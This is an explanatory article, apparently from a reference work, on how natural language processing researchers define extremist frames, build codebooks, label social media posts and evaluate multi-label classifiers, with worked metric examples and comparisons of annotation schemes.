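# Automated detection of extremist narratives on social media

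## Frames, narratives and multi-label classifiers

Researchers in natural language processing detect extremist narratives with classifiers, programs that assign a social media post whichever labels on a fixed list apply to it. Each label stands for a frame, a recurring way in which extremist movements present the world, such as a threatened "us" against an enemy, a target group as vermin or demons, or violence as a duty to God. One post may contain several frames.

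There is no agreed definition of extremism. *A Survey on Extremism Analysis Using Natural Language Processing* (Torregrosa, Bello-Orgaz and colleagues, 2021) defines it as an ideological movement contrary to a society's democratic and ethical values, which may or may not use violence. According to *Down the Rabbit Hole* (Govers, Feldman and colleagues, 2021), a review of 51 detection studies, the European Union and the large platforms tie the word more closely to support for political violence against civilians. The first definition covers many posts that the second leaves out, so two classifiers for "extremism" may detect rather different things.

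### What a frame is

The word "frame" became common in sociology largely through Erving Goffman's *Frame Analysis* (1974). Goffman's frames are "schemata of interpretation" with which people "locate, perceive, identify, and label" what happens around them, as quoted in *Framing Processes and Social Movements* (Benford and Snow, 2000). Depending on their frame, someone who sees a crowd running down a street may take it for a race or a panic.

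Goffman's frames organise a person's experience. To find frames in a text, a researcher needs a definition that applies to texts, and most computational work borrows one from communication research. Entman (1993), in *Framing*, defined framing as selecting some aspects of a perceived reality and making them more salient, meaning more noticeable, meaningful or memorable. A frame can define a problem, name its cause, pass a moral judgement and suggest a remedy. His example is the Cold War frame in American news, which treated certain foreign civil wars as problems, blamed communist rebels, condemned atheistic aggression and recommended American support for the other side. A frame need not do all four. A single sentence may do several, and many sentences do none.

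Entman illustrated the power of selection with an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. They asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. When one programme was described as saving 200 people for certain, 72% chose it. When the same programme was described as one under which 400 people would die, 22% chose it. Entman cautioned that a frame in a text may not influence its readers, because their own beliefs may block it. A frame classifier therefore measures the frames in posts but not their effect on readers. He added that frames also work by omission. A program that processes one post at a time can detect little of what the writer left out.

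Benford and Snow, sociologists of protest, describe three tasks that frames perform for a movement, using the names they gave them in 1988. Diagnostic framing identifies a problem and someone to blame, prognostic framing proposes a solution, and motivational framing gives people a reason to act, moving them "from the balcony to the barricades". Diagnostic framing includes adversarial framing, which draws a line between good and evil and places the movement's opponents on the side of evil. Extremist frames fit this scheme fairly well. Portraying a group as a hated enemy is diagnostic, and presenting violence as a religious duty is both prognostic and motivational.

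This theory is somewhat at odds with the classifiers developed in papers that cite it. For Benford and Snow, a frame is the product of argument among activists, their rivals and the media, and it keeps changing. A classifier can assign only frames from a fixed list, called a taxonomy, which reflects the frames as they were when someone wrote the list.

### Frame, topic, ideology and hate speech

An invented post from a town quarrelling over its library reads, "The hill people took our library money. They have never cared about the valley. Town hall, Thursday at seven, be there."

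The first post is about library funding. Another post on the same topic, "The library closes on Friday, please return your books by noon", carries no frame because it contains no blame and no request beyond returning the books. The first post carries two frames if the taxonomy has labels for "us against them" and "call to action". Both would remain if the topic were a bus route instead.

An ideology is larger than a frame, and Benford and Snow describe it as a fairly broad, coherent and durable set of beliefs. A socialist who thinks the rich always starve public services could have written the library post, and so could a separatist who wants the valley to govern itself. In *Clarifying the Relationship between Framing and Ideology*, Snow and Benford call ideology a cultural resource that people draw on when they frame an issue, but they deny that it determines the resulting frame. So a frame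 in a post is weak evidence of its author's ideology.

A narrative is the larger story that frames build up over many posts. In the invented town, the narrative might be that the hill has exploited the valley for generations and that the valley must break away. *Mapping News Narratives Using LLMs and Narrative-Structured Text Embeddings* (2024) distinguishes the two by complexity, since a narrative can be compressed into a frame but not recovered from it. It also acknowledges that the distinction blurs in practice, and many researchers use the two words loosely.

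Govers and colleagues reproduce United Nations wording that describes hate speech as attacking or demeaning people for their religion, ethnicity, nationality, race, gender or another identity factor. The library post is hostile to the hill people, but living on a hill is not really an identity factor of that kind. Hate speech without an extremist narrative is also common. A bare ethnic slur is hate speech, but it may include no account of who is to blame or what should be done. Torregrosa and colleagues treat hate speech as one manifestation of extremism and warn against using the words as synonyms. *Beyond the pale* (2026), a study of extremist speech in the text companies use to train language models, separates the two in its coding scheme, with one code for hate speech without extremist narratives and others for left-wing, right-wing and violent right-wing narratives.

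Real posts, like the invented ones, can carry more than one frame. Pera, Jude and colleagues (2025), in *Framing Unionization on Facebook*, applied a classifier with five frames, including the diagnostic, prognostic and motivational ones, to 157,883 posts by American labour unions. About one post in nine carried none of the five. The typical shares of the frames, from 41% for diagnostic down to 15% for motivational, total 147%, so many posts must carry more than one. Pera and colleagues also measured topics separately and found 308, but many were specific to one union, such as nursing or teaching, so it was the frames that allowed them to compare a nurses' union with a roofers' union.

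### Who wants such classifiers

Researchers want to measure narratives across more posts than they could read themselves. In *Leader-driven or Leaderless*, Nefriana, Yan and colleagues (2025) followed anti-Semitic and Islamophobic Facebook groups over ten years and used a classifier to detect eight extremist frames in 310,532 English-language posts. Domination by a few active members was associated with more uniform messaging in the Islamophobic groups but a wider spread of frames in the anti-Semitic groups. This comparison depends on the classifier making similar mistakes in both kinds of group, because missing a frame more often in one kind would look like a difference in rhetoric.

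Platforms and security analysts have a more practical need, to decide what a person should look at first. Reading extremist material all day does serious psychological harm, and Talat, Schlichtkrull and colleagues (2025) argue in *Pathways to Radicalisation* that classifiers can reduce how much of it people must read. But they doubt verdicts on single posts. Radicalisation unfolds over months, across platforms and through videos and memes as well as text, so a label on one post captures little of it.

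Human review remains necessary even in research. *Beyond the pale* reports a close reading of 30 texts picked out by three classifiers, each with its own definition of extremism. Each classifier had found extremist material that matched its definition but had also picked out texts that were not extremist.

### From a post to a set of labels

In most of these systems, a language model turns the text of a post into a list of numbers that represents its wording and context, and a final layer converts those numbers into one score per frame, usually between 0 and 1. The scores are independent and need not add up to 1, so a post can have two labels or none. This is called multi-label classification, whereas the more familiar single-label classification gives each post exactly one label.

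The classifier then assigns each label whose score passes a threshold. Suppose the library post scores 0.91 for "us against them", 0.64 for "call to action" and 0.03 for "dehumanisation". With a threshold of 0.5 it gets the first two labels, and with a threshold of 0.7 it gets only the first. Raising the threshold tends to reduce false alarms but miss more posts.

People first have to label example posts by hand, following written definitions called a codebook. Researchers then train the model on most of the examples and hold back the rest as a test set. Pera and colleagues trained on 80% of their examples and tested on the other 20%.

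### What the scores mean

Every result on a test set is calculated from four counts, which are true positives, false positives, false negatives and true negatives. For example, a test set might contain 1,000 posts, of which 50 carry a given frame, and a classifier might flag 60 posts.

| | Frame present | Frame absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 920 | 940 |
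| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The usual measures are different ways of dividing these numbers.

| Measure | What it is | Here |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | share of all decisions that are right | (30 + 920) / 1,000 = 95% |
| Precision | share of flagged posts that carry the frame | 30 / 60 = 0.50 |
| Recall | share of posts with the frame that the classifier flags | 30 / 50 = 0.60 |
| F1 | harmonic mean of precision and recall | 2 × 0.50 × 0.60 / (0.50 + 0.60) = 0.55 |
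| False-positive rate | share of posts without the frame that the classifier flags | 30 / 950 = 3.2% |

Researchers seldom rely on accuracy for rare frames, because a program that never flags anything can still score highly. If 50 of 1,000 posts contain a frame, such a program is 95% accurate. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays close to the lower of the two. A program that flagged all 1,000 posts would have a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.05, so its F1 would be 0.10, whereas the ordinary average would be 0.53.

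A classifier that detects several frames has an F1 score for each, and macro-F1 is the unweighted average of those scores. The classifier of Pera and colleagues scored 0.78 on the diagnostic and community frames, 0.75 on engagement, and 0.68 on the prognostic and motivational frames, for a macro-F1 of 0.73. The motivational frame, with 29 examples in the test set, counts as much as the diagnostic frame, with 84, so chance results on a few posts with a rare label can change the macro-F1.

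### From word lists to language models

*Structuring the Space of Perspectives* (2026) recounts that early attempts to find frames in news used topic models, which group words that tend to occur together. Work on extremism relied heavily on word lists and counts, which can detect some differences in language. Torregrosa and colleagues report that extremist texts use more first- and third-person plural pronouns than ordinary texts and have a more negative tone. But a word list cannot distinguish between the meanings of an ambiguous word such as "jihad", which can mean an inner spiritual struggle, a defensive war or an unprovoked attack.

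Etudo (2017), in *Automatically Detecting the Resonance of Terrorist Movement Frames on the Web*, tried to implement framing theory in software. This doctoral thesis uses propaganda from several very different organisations to derive an ontology, a formal vocabulary of entities and relations such as "has enemy" or "is complicit with". Etudo then trained programs to extract those entities and relations from new text. The quality was uneven, with an F1 of 0.88 for mentions of religions and 0.22 for mentions of tactics. Finally, Etudo compared the relations in an individual's forum posts with those in a group's propaganda and counted a close match as resonance.

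Etudo tested the method on 73 members of a Muslim discussion forum, having read their posts and judged 40 members sympathetic to both al-Qaeda's Arabian branch and Islamic State. Measured against the al-Qaeda material, a simple rule found 36 of the 40, a recall of 0.90, at a precision of 0.78. It also flagged 10 of the other 33 members, a false-positive rate of 30%. At that rate, an analyst would face mostly false alarms on any forum where sympathisers are few. Since no member in the test sympathised with only one of the two groups, the result cannot show whether the method can distinguish their frames.

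Two years later, Kursuncu, Gaur and colleagues (2019) addressed the ambiguity problem in *Modeling Islamist Extremist Communications on Social Media using Contextual Dimensions*. They trained three sets of word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers so that words with similar usage are close together. One set came from the Qur'an and collections of the Prophet's sayings, one from the writings of Islamic State and extremist ideologues, and one from a hate speech corpus. "Jihad" thus had three representations, and the classifier could use all of them. Religion, ideology and hate were inputs rather than frame labels, and the classifier output only whether a Twitter user was extremist.

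On 300 held-out users, the combined model reached a precision of 0.97, a recall of 0.89 and an F1 of 0.93, compared with an F1 of 0.84 for an earlier method. Kursuncu and colleagues prioritized precision because a false positive here means calling an ordinary Muslim an extremist, and they intended the tool as an aid to human review. The test was easier than real use would be, partly because its two classes were almost equal in size. Each "non-extremist user" was a cluster of about a dozen tweets on similar topics, while the extremist accounts averaged 88 tweets, so the classifier may have partly learned how the researchers assembled the two groups. They had also removed 49 accounts from the extremist side as probable labelling errors before splitting off the test set.

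Neither study assigned frames to individual posts, and researchers have since replaced the methods of both, so the 0.93 from 2019 is not a good benchmark for a frame classifier today. The newer methods use encoder models such as BERT and RoBERTa, which learn from large amounts of general text and represent each word based on the words around it. This deals with much of the "jihad" problem without three hand-picked libraries. Earlier reviews had found that neural networks scored 5 to 20% lower than older methods on F1, but Govers and colleagues found that encoder models outperformed everything else by 2021. Researchers adapt these models by fine-tuning them, which means training them further on labelled examples of the task. Pera and colleagues first trained their model on unlabelled union posts, so that it learned how unions write, and then fine-tuned it on posts with frame labels.

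The latest step is prompting, in which a researcher describes the frames in plain language and asks a large language model to apply them. *Computational frame analysis revisited* (2025), a study of news about mpox, quotes Entman's definition of framing in its prompt and asks the model to define each frame by its problem, cause, moral judgement and remedy. Researchers can label posts this way without any training examples, but they still need posts labelled by people to check whether the model's labels are right.

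## Choosing the frames and writing the codebook

Nefriana and colleagues looked for eight frames in Facebook hate groups. They started from five frames that VandenBerg described in 2021, which jihadist organisations such as al-Qaeda and Islamic State use to make political violence look legitimate: defensive, moralistic, legalistic, imperialistic and apocalyptic. Nefriana and colleagues considered this list incomplete, so they added themes from other studies of extremist rhetoric, namely the division of the world into "us" and "them", the demonisation of outsiders and the glorification of leaders. They then reworked the combined list using grounded theory, in which researchers derive categories by repeatedly comparing cases.

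The codebook has one to three criteria for each of the eight frames. Annotators read one or a few sentences along with the surrounding text, compare them with every frame, and select each frame that has a criterion that fits. These are the criteria for five of the frames.

| Frame | What annotators look for |
|---|---|
| Justification of violence | Moral reasoning at odds with the mainstream that justifies violence; false arguments that deny, cover up or excuse past or imagined violence |
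| Victimisation | The writer or the writer's group as victim of another group; real or imagined social harm from a group |
| Imminent war or crisis | A conflict that allows no compromise and is dangerous to ignore; war as the only solution; a call for action against an imminent threat |
| Legitimacy | Links between the group's behaviour or beliefs and figures, texts or symbols, often outdated ones |
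| Heroic | Romantic accounts of the group's actions; praise of a charismatic leader; personal sacrifice for the cause |

The other three, us versus them, dehumanisation and demonisation, and religious, have counterparts in other researchers' schemes, and the differences matter a good deal.

### Other lists and their origins

In *Fear and Loathing on the Frontline*, Gerard, Theisen and colleagues (2024) studied othering by Russian and Ukrainian war bloggers on Telegram. Othering is the portrayal of an outside group as fundamentally different and threatening. They started from a 2008 model of collective hatred by the psychologist Stephen Reicher and colleagues, in which a group forms a close "us", excludes certain people, comes to see them as a threat, sees itself as virtuous, and finally celebrates the outsiders' destruction as a defence of virtue.

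Gerard and colleagues drew four categories from this process. The first two are threats to culture or identity, such as a claim that Ukrainian schools are erasing the Russian language, and threats to survival or physical security, such as a claim that Ukraine is about to build a nuclear bomb. The other two are vilification, which presents the out-group as inherently evil, and explicit dehumanisation, which compares it to animals, objects or spirits. The self-praise in Reicher's model has no category, so a post that only glorifies the writer's own soldiers would get no label here, although it would count as heroic in the eight-frame scheme.

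In their comparison with a corpus from Gab, a platform popular with the American far right, about 87% of the hate speech posts contained othering, but only 51% of the posts with othering were hate speech. This suggests that such a list can capture othering that a hate speech label alone would miss.

Naseem, Geislinger and colleagues (2025), in *POLAR*, needed definitions that would work in 22 languages and for subjects as far apart as the Tigray war and Italian justice reform. They chose six "manifestations" of polarisation, which they regard as rhetorical tactics:

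- stereotyping, which gives all members of a group the same traits
- vilification, which defames a group through exaggeration or misrepresentation
- dehumanisation
- extreme language and absolutism
- lack of empathy for other viewpoints or experiences
- invalidation, the denial of a group's identity or existence

Much polarised speech is ordinary partisan anger, so this list has no label for justifying violence.

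A more elaborate scheme came from linguistics. *Annotating linguistic features of extreme narratives* (Baider and Gregoriou, 2024) presents a review, done for an EU-funded project, of earlier annotation schemes and assembles a new one. Annotators record whether a text shows in-group superiority, perceived threat, hostility, fear of the out-group, incitement to violence, intolerance, and polarisation or othering. They also choose the in-group and out-group from 30 categories, mark emotions and appeals to authority, and score the parts of a story, such as an initiating event, a consequence, a helper and an opponent. Because it covers the parts of a story, this scheme captures narratives more closely than a list of frames can.

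By contrast, *A Dataset for the Detection of Dehumanizing Language* (Engelmann, Trolle and Hardmeier, 2024) covers a single frame, dehumanisation. Two annotators judged 918 passages from film and television subtitles and political forums. A passage counted as dehumanising if it met at least one of five criteria based on earlier psychological and computational work.

### The same frame in different schemes

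The table sets out how each group of researchers handles three of the frames that people most often associate with extremism.

| Scheme | Us versus them | Dehumanisation | Religious justification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nefriana and colleagues | Individual behaviour raised to the level of a group; "we" or "they" together with a named group; or a conflict that allows no compromise | Discriminatory description of a group; a whole group as inferior in intelligence, ability or morals; or an analogy or sarcasm that makes people inhuman or evil | A particular reading of religious texts or beliefs as the exclusive truth |
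| Gerard and colleagues | No separate label, since all four categories presuppose it | Comparison of the out-group with animals, objects or spirits | No label |
| Naseem and colleagues | An example within extreme language, beside words such as "always" and "never" | Comparison with animals, machines or objects, or any other denial of humanity, dignity or individuality | No label; "religious" is a type of polarisation, meaning conflict between religious groups |
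| Baider and Gregoriou | Any construction of an us/them dichotomy | No yes-or-no label; dehumanising metaphors are among the linguistic signs of extreme speech | No separate label; religious vocabulary is a sign, and a religious expert can be an appeal to authority |
| Engelmann and colleagues | No label | Negative evaluation of a target group, denial of agency, moral disgust, or a harmful comparison with an animal or an object | No label |

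The us-versus-them frame is hard to isolate because it is close to what extremism means. In the POLAR scheme, annotators first decide whether a post is polarised, and the signs include negative attitudes to out-groups and blind support for the in-group. They then mark manifestations of polarisation, where "us versus them" shares a label with any sweeping use of "worst" or "never". The number of posts with extreme language therefore can't be used as a count of the us-versus-them frame.

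The definitions of dehumanisation differ in breadth. One example sentence that Engelmann and colleagues gave their annotators expresses hatred of a religious group and disgust at being near its members. It doesn't compare the group to anything, so under Gerard and colleagues' definition it would be vilification at most. Such cases are common. Of the 55 passages that both annotators marked as dehumanising, 16 were negative evaluations of a group and 23 contained animal metaphors. A classifier trained on one of these datasets to detect dehumanisation would probably do badly on the other, even if it had learned the first dataset's definition perfectly.

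Religious justification is the frame these schemes cover least. Only the eight-frame scheme has a label for it, and that label covers claims to exclusive truth, which need not involve violence. The closest label elsewhere is "indirect repression" in *Mapping Violence* (Tasnim, Sen Gupta and colleagues, 2024), a study of Bangla posts about communal violence, meaning violence between religious, ethnic or other communities. *Mapping Violence* defines the label to include asking God, or a powerful body such as the state, to harm someone. None of these schemes has a label specifically for the frame that violence is a duty to God. An analyst using the eight-frame scheme could search for posts with both the religious and the justification-of-violence labels, but would then have to check that each post used religion to justify the violence.

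### Hard cases

Short definitions can be hard to apply to awkward posts. If the invented post "They are vermin" appears with no surrounding text, a reader can't tell who "they" are. It would still count as dehumanising in POLAR, because the model sentence in the annotators' guidelines has exactly this form. In the eight-frame codebook, the analogy has to describe a group of people, so the annotator would need a neighbouring sentence to identify one. Baider and Gregoriou allow "other/unclear" as an out-group.

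Engelmann and colleagues count animal metaphors even when they describe one man rather than a group. When they ran a trained classifier over their larger unlabelled collection, it flagged a passage that compared ending a relationship to pulling off a leech. They present this as an example of a subtler find, but it is a false positive for someone looking for extremist narratives.

Grammar can matter too. According to Baider and Gregoriou, Facebook's reviewers had to leave up a post that called migrants filthy but delete one that called them filth. The noun turned an expression of disgust into a well-known racist metaphor.

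Reported speech is harder to code, because a writer can repeat a frame in full while rejecting it. Engelmann and colleagues exclude retellings of dehumanising incidents, which lack the force of the original insult, unless the writer was the target. Their annotators chose "not sure" when writers dehumanised themselves, which happened in about one passage in 200.

The eight-frame codebook has only criteria for including a post, and none of them deals with quotation. POLAR annotators were advised to consider overall meaning, yet they applied the labels "polarised" and "vilification" to an English news headline about Black officers who received 16 million dollars after a white colleague's racial comments. They may have been labelling the event in the headline or the tone they heard in it.

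Language models also have difficulty with quoted hate speech. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher, 2025) tested three models on sentences that quote a hateful statement in order to condemn it. The best of the three, Llama-3, misclassified 94% of them. A codebook that leaves annotators to decide how to label quotations is likely to produce a classifier that makes some of the same errors.

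Posts that quote scripture or express religious conviction without hostility are also hard to code. An invented example is "There is one God and only one way to Him. Evening prayer is at seven." This post meets the criterion in the eight-frame codebook, which is presenting a particular belief as the exclusive truth. It does not meet the shorter definition in the body of the same paper, which requires that religious texts or beliefs be used to justify or promote extremist views or actions. Nefriana and colleagues used a third, much narrower definition when they instructed ChatGPT to paraphrase their example posts for publication. In that instruction, the religious frame means promoting a religious duty to hate Muslims. The number of posts coded as "religious" in a collection could differ several times over depending on the definition.

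The codebook's sample post for the frame ranks God above men, men above women, and women above children, and warns of ruin for those who disobey. The post is authoritarian, but it doesn't name an enemy or call for violence.

Annotators can disagree even about openly violent scripture. In Baider and Gregoriou's pilot study, one comment attributed to Muslims a verse that prescribes death for sex between men, although the wording is from Leviticus, in the Bible. One annotator chose the most serious category, "dangerous", because the comment indirectly called for the death of gay people. Another chose a milder category because the comment contained no direct call for harm and its writer had little influence over the audience. It is unclear whether the writer was attacking gay people, Muslims or both.

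Implied dehumanisation is even harder to code. Suppose someone in the invented town with the library quarrel writes, "Somebody should disinfect the reading room, the hill people have been in." The post treats the hill people as a contamination without comparing anyone to vermin. It probably qualifies as sarcasm that makes people inhuman under the eight-frame codebook, and Engelmann and colleagues could file it under moral disgust, but it would fall outside Gerard and colleagues' category of explicit dehumanisation.

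In POLAR, whether a post counts as dehumanisation can depend on how broadly the annotator reads the definition's closing phrase about any other denial of humanity, dignity or individuality. The published English examples suggest that annotators read it very broadly. They applied the label to a complaint that the radical left lies a lot, and to a remark that a rational society would not make school shootings part of its national identity.

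Some implications depend on knowledge from outside the post. One passage in Engelmann and colleagues' data turns the surname of Gavin Newsom, then governor of California, into "slime" by changing its ending. A reader who has never heard of Newsom could mistake the altered name for a real surname.

### Overlap, and a definition without violence

A post may carry several frames, so some overlap between frames is acceptable. Of the 316 Russian posts that people labelled for Gerard and colleagues, 78 had no othering, and the other 238 received 425 labels, or about 1.8 each. Overlap becomes a problem when frames are defined so similarly that almost any post that fits one also fits another.

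The eight-frame codebook has three sample posts that each illustrate two frames:

- A post that writes off tens of millions of Black Americans as criminals and parasites appears under us versus them, and again under dehumanisation.
- A writer's account of a robbery by two Indigenous people, followed by a comparison of the shoppers in a mall to the aliens in a *Star Wars* bar, appears under dehumanisation and under victimisation.
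- The post about God, men, women and children appears under legitimacy and under religious.

The robbery post contains a grievance and a separate dehumanising comparison, and an annotator can point to each. The other two pairs are harder to separate. Calling a whole group inferior, a criterion for dehumanisation, nearly always involves generalising from the behaviour of individuals to the group, a criterion for us versus them. Scripture is one of the "texts" a writer can use to claim legitimacy, so most religious posts will also meet the criterion for legitimacy.

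Conflict without compromise is a criterion for two frames, us versus them and imminent war, and a refusal to compromise is also part of the paper's short definition of a third, justification of violence. That definition doesn't mention violence. It describes a hate group that presents its beliefs as absolute moral truth and rejects dialogue. In the codebook the same frame is called "moral justification of violence", and both of its criteria involve violence, one of them covering the denial of past atrocities. A strict pacifist sect could fit the short definition, while a calm argument that the victims of a massacre deserved it might fit only the codebook's. The annotators worked from the codebook, so the trained classifier should be closer to that version, and a reader who knows only the short definition would misinterpret the results.

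Overlap between frames matters more in this study because Nefriana and colleagues later gave each post only its highest-scoring frame, reasoning that Facebook posts are short, with a median of 25 words. When two frames fit a post equally well, small differences between scores decide which one enters the statistics. Legitimacy, one of the broadest frames, was the most common in many of the groups. Imminent war or crisis was not the highest-scoring frame for any post, although the collection included the first eight months of the war that began in October 2023. That is more likely to reflect the scoring and the definitions than an absence of such talk.

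Baider and Gregoriou found a similar overlap in their pilot study of 250 comments in Greek and English. Annotators tended to apply the labels polarisation and in-group superiority to the same comments, so the researchers decided to drop superiority. They also planned to drop sadness, jealousy and some of the story parts, which annotators could not identify reliably.

### Choices in building a list

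A longer list of frames permits finer comparisons but leaves fewer examples of each frame. Tasnim and colleagues classified Bangla comments by the kind of community under attack (religious, ethnic, other communal or non-communal), and their model reached a macro-F1 of 0.37. When they divided each of these four classes by kind of expression (derogation, antipathy, prejudice or repression), macro-F1 fell to 0.19, and the model scored zero on six of the 16 resulting classes. Much of the fall comes from classes with hardly any examples, since the "other communal" class had only 62 comments before they divided it into four.

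One compromise is to write fine-grained criteria but train on a coarse label. Engelmann and colleagues used five criteria to reach a single yes-or-no label. Separate labels would have left them with five agreed examples each of moral disgust and objectification. The eight-frame scheme keeps its rare frames separate, so it has only 18 examples of imminent war among 940 labelled texts.

Researchers can write a codebook for one ideology or for several. Definitions for a single movement can name its enemies and its coded words, but results obtained with them do not carry over easily to other movements, as the conversion of VandenBerg's jihadist list for use on anti-Semitic and Islamophobic groups illustrates. Nefriana and colleagues report that their eight frames cover every case in their samples from Facebook and the white supremacist forum Stormfront. They developed the frames and the codebook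 with those samples at hand, so this is weak evidence that the list would suit, say, a separatist movement or violent environmentalists.

Tasnim et al. and Naseem et al. avoid part of the problem by recording the kind of group under attack separately from the manner of the attack. Dehumanisation can then have one definition whether the target is a religion or a political party. The list of targets may still fit some places badly. In Khmer, the language of Cambodia, 73% of the polarised posts were assigned the target type "other".

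A list of frames can be flat or hierarchical. In POLAR's hierarchy, annotators can assign a manifestation, such as dehumanisation, only to posts they have judged to be polarised. This saves work and prevents contradictory labels, but a post judged not to be polarised cannot be recorded as dehumanising. A flat list avoids this problem and lets researchers see which frames occur together without deciding on the combinations in advance.

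Some schemes rank categories by severity instead. Tasnim and colleagues decided against ranking their four kinds of expression. They argue that a derogatory comment can be more aggressive than a threat, so a fixed order would misrepresent many comments. Baider and Gregoriou tried a graded scale from derogatory through exclusionary to dangerous extreme speech. After the pilot, they concluded that the top and bottom grades added little to the familiar labels "hate speech" and "offensive speech".

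Finally, the annotators and the classifier need a way to record that a post contains none of the frames. Gerard and colleagues use an explicit "none" label, which the model predicts like any other. Tasnim and colleagues treat the absence of all labels as non-violent. Either works, although an explicit label distinguishes a post that an annotator judged harmless from one that the annotator skipped.

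The eight-frame codebook has no label for posts that fit none of the frames. An annotator could presumably leave every frame unselected, but the analysis then assigns each post its top-scoring frame. Every English-language post in the groups therefore counts towards some extremist frame, even though Nefriana and colleagues note that not all posts there are hateful. For example, a birthday greeting would have to be classified as legitimacy, heroic or one of the other six frames.

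### How the wording changes a model's labels

When researchers prompt a language model, the definition is part of the input, so they can measure the effect of its wording directly. Melis and colleagues did this for hate speech. They collected 20 definitions from research papers, platform rules, official documents and chatbots, and broke them down into 14 components. Their basic definition uses four of these and covers content that conveys malevolent intentions towards a group or individual because of inherent characteristics attributed to the group. Other components include a list of such characteristics, the possible consequences of hate speech, a statement that it can be implicit, and an exception for attacks on someone's personality, ideas or opinions.

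They recombined the components in fixed wording, so that definitions differed only in which components they included. Then they asked three open models, Llama-3, Mistral and Flan-T5, to label 3,901 texts from each of three datasets, with no examples in the prompt. HateCheck consists of synthetic test sentences, *Learning from the Worst* contains difficult cases that people wrote to fool a classifier, and *Measuring Hate Speech* contains real social media comments.

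Two of the definitions allow a particularly clean comparison because both contain the list of characteristics and the possible consequences, but one ends with the exception and the other with the statement about implicit hate. The table lists the macro-F1 for the definition with the exception first, followed by the macro-F1 for the one with the implicit-hate statement.

| Model | HateCheck | *Learning from the Worst* | *Measuring Hate Speech* |
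|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 | 0.77 / 0.76 | 0.73 / 0.72 | 0.74 / 0.71 |
| Mistral | 0.74 / 0.82 | 0.53 / 0.62 | 0.76 / 0.78 |
| Flan-T5 | 0.75 / 0.75 | 0.63 / 0.63 | 0.75 / 0.74 |

Swapping the exception in the definition for a statement about implicit hate changed Mistral's score by up to nine points. It made almost no difference to Flan-T5, and Llama-3 scored slightly higher with the exception. Mistral's score changed because the exception made it more cautious about calling anything hateful, while the statement about implicit hate made it less cautious. With the exception in the definition, Mistral's error rate on harmless HateCheck sentences that look hateful was 23%, down from 35% without any definition, but its error rate on disguised and implicit hate rose from about 20% to 29%.

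A longer definition was not reliably better. Flan-T5 did better with a definition than without one on all three datasets, but even the best definition raised its score by only about four points on HateCheck, three on *Learning from the Worst* and one on *Measuring Hate Speech*. Llama-3 scored 0.85 on HateCheck without a definition and at most 0.80 with one, possibly because HateCheck had been in its training data. Small changes in phrasing also affected scores. Llama-3 scored 0.74 with the definition that came with *Measuring Hate Speech* and 0.71 with the basic definition, which has the same four components in different words.

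These experiments concern hate speech rather than frames, and Melis and colleagues lacked the computing power to run the largest models available at the time. Newer and larger models may be less sensitive to such changes. Still, it would be unwise to assume that a model will apply a frame definition as its author intended, particularly when the definition has a clause like "or otherwise denying their humanity". A researcher can check by having the model classify the same hand-labelled posts with two versions of the definition and reading the posts whose labels change.

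A fine-tuned encoder model such as RoBERTa normally receives no definition of a frame. It learns what a frame is only from training examples that annotators have labeled, so any ambiguity in the codebook affects the model through their decisions.

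## Collecting posts and labelling them

Violent posts are so rare on a large platform that a random sample contains almost none. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) had people label random samples, in eight languages, of all 375 million public tweets from one day in September 2022. On average, 0.29% of the tweets were hateful and 0.025% were violently hateful. The English sample of 30,000 tweets contained 58 hateful ones, of which one was violent. At the average rate, a researcher would have to label about 400,000 random tweets to find 100 examples of violent hate speech.

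Researchers therefore collect posts selectively, and their method of selection largely fixes how common each frame will be in the data.

### Keywords, known groups and older datasets

Many collections start with keywords. *Beyond Dataset Creation* (Riabi, Mouilleron and colleagues, 2024) describes COUNTER, a dataset of radical content in English, French and Arabic that a contractor gathered using a list of keywords tied to geopolitical events. The posts came from Facebook, Twitter, Telegram, Reddit and 4chan, but on Facebook and Telegram the contractor could search only public groups and channels.

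For POLAR, Naseem and colleagues had native speakers choose keywords for particular events in each language. The share of posts that annotators judged to be polarised ranged from 11% in Hausa to 91% in Khmer. These percentages depend on the keywords and events, so they are a poor measure of how polarised Hausa or Khmer speakers are. *Directions in Abusive Language Training Data*, a 2020 review of 63 datasets, warns that a collection tied to one event may not generalise. It also notes that researchers have sampled far-right communities more than far-left ones, so classifiers may learn a right-wing style of writing along with the features of hate speech.

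Another approach is to collect posts from places where extremists are known to gather. Gaikwad, Ahirrao and colleagues (2023) review many such collections in *Multi-Ideology, Multiclass Online Extremism Dataset, and Its Evaluation Using Machine Learning*. In one, experts read 10,568 posts from the forum Stormfront and marked only 1,119, about one in ten, as hateful. Other researchers begin with a few "seed" accounts and add the accounts connected to them. One team went from five accounts to 1,345 and then to 119,156. The link to the original extremists gets weaker with each step, and the collection is likely to include journalists, opponents and people who are just curious.

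Some researchers label the account instead of the post. A widely used collection contains 17,350 tweets from 112 accounts that supported Islamic State, and Gaikwad and colleagues treat all of the tweets as extremist, which would include any about everyday subjects. Datasets with few authors are also a problem. The 2020 review reports that in one popular dataset, 99% of the racist tweets came from a single person. A classifier could do well on that dataset by learning how this person writes.

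Gaikwad and colleagues also built their own dataset, mostly from older ones. They combined the Islamic State tweets with posts from Stormfront and Gab, added 4,000 newer tweets found by keyword, and sorted everything into propaganda, radicalisation and recruitment. They used a topic model to assign these labels, without annotators reading the posts. The model found three groups of co-occurring words for each ideology. They compared these groups with 200 seed examples from earlier research and gave every post in a group the label of the closest seeds, although they acknowledge that the similarities were small.

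Their best classifier reached an F1 of 0.68. That score measures how well it reproduced the topic model's labels, and it's unclear how often a person would agree with those labels. They validated the labels with statistical tests showing that the three classes use different words. But a topic model separates posts by their words, so the classes would probably have passed even if none of them contained recruitment. A Kazakh dataset in their review has a similar flaw. Its creators labelled posts containing certain keywords as extremist, and a classifier then reached an accuracy of 0.99, presumably by learning those keywords.

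### What researchers lost when platforms closed access

Collecting posts in these ways requires access to a platform's data, which has become much harder to get. Twitter, now X, withdrew its free research interface for academics in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle the following year (Boutopoulou, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*, 2026). CrowdTangle let researchers search posts by keyword and download them in bulk. Misinformation researchers at the University of Technology Sydney write that they had used it to analyse the influence of far-right Facebook accounts during the Covid pandemic (UTS, *Meta just closed vital online research tool*, 2024).

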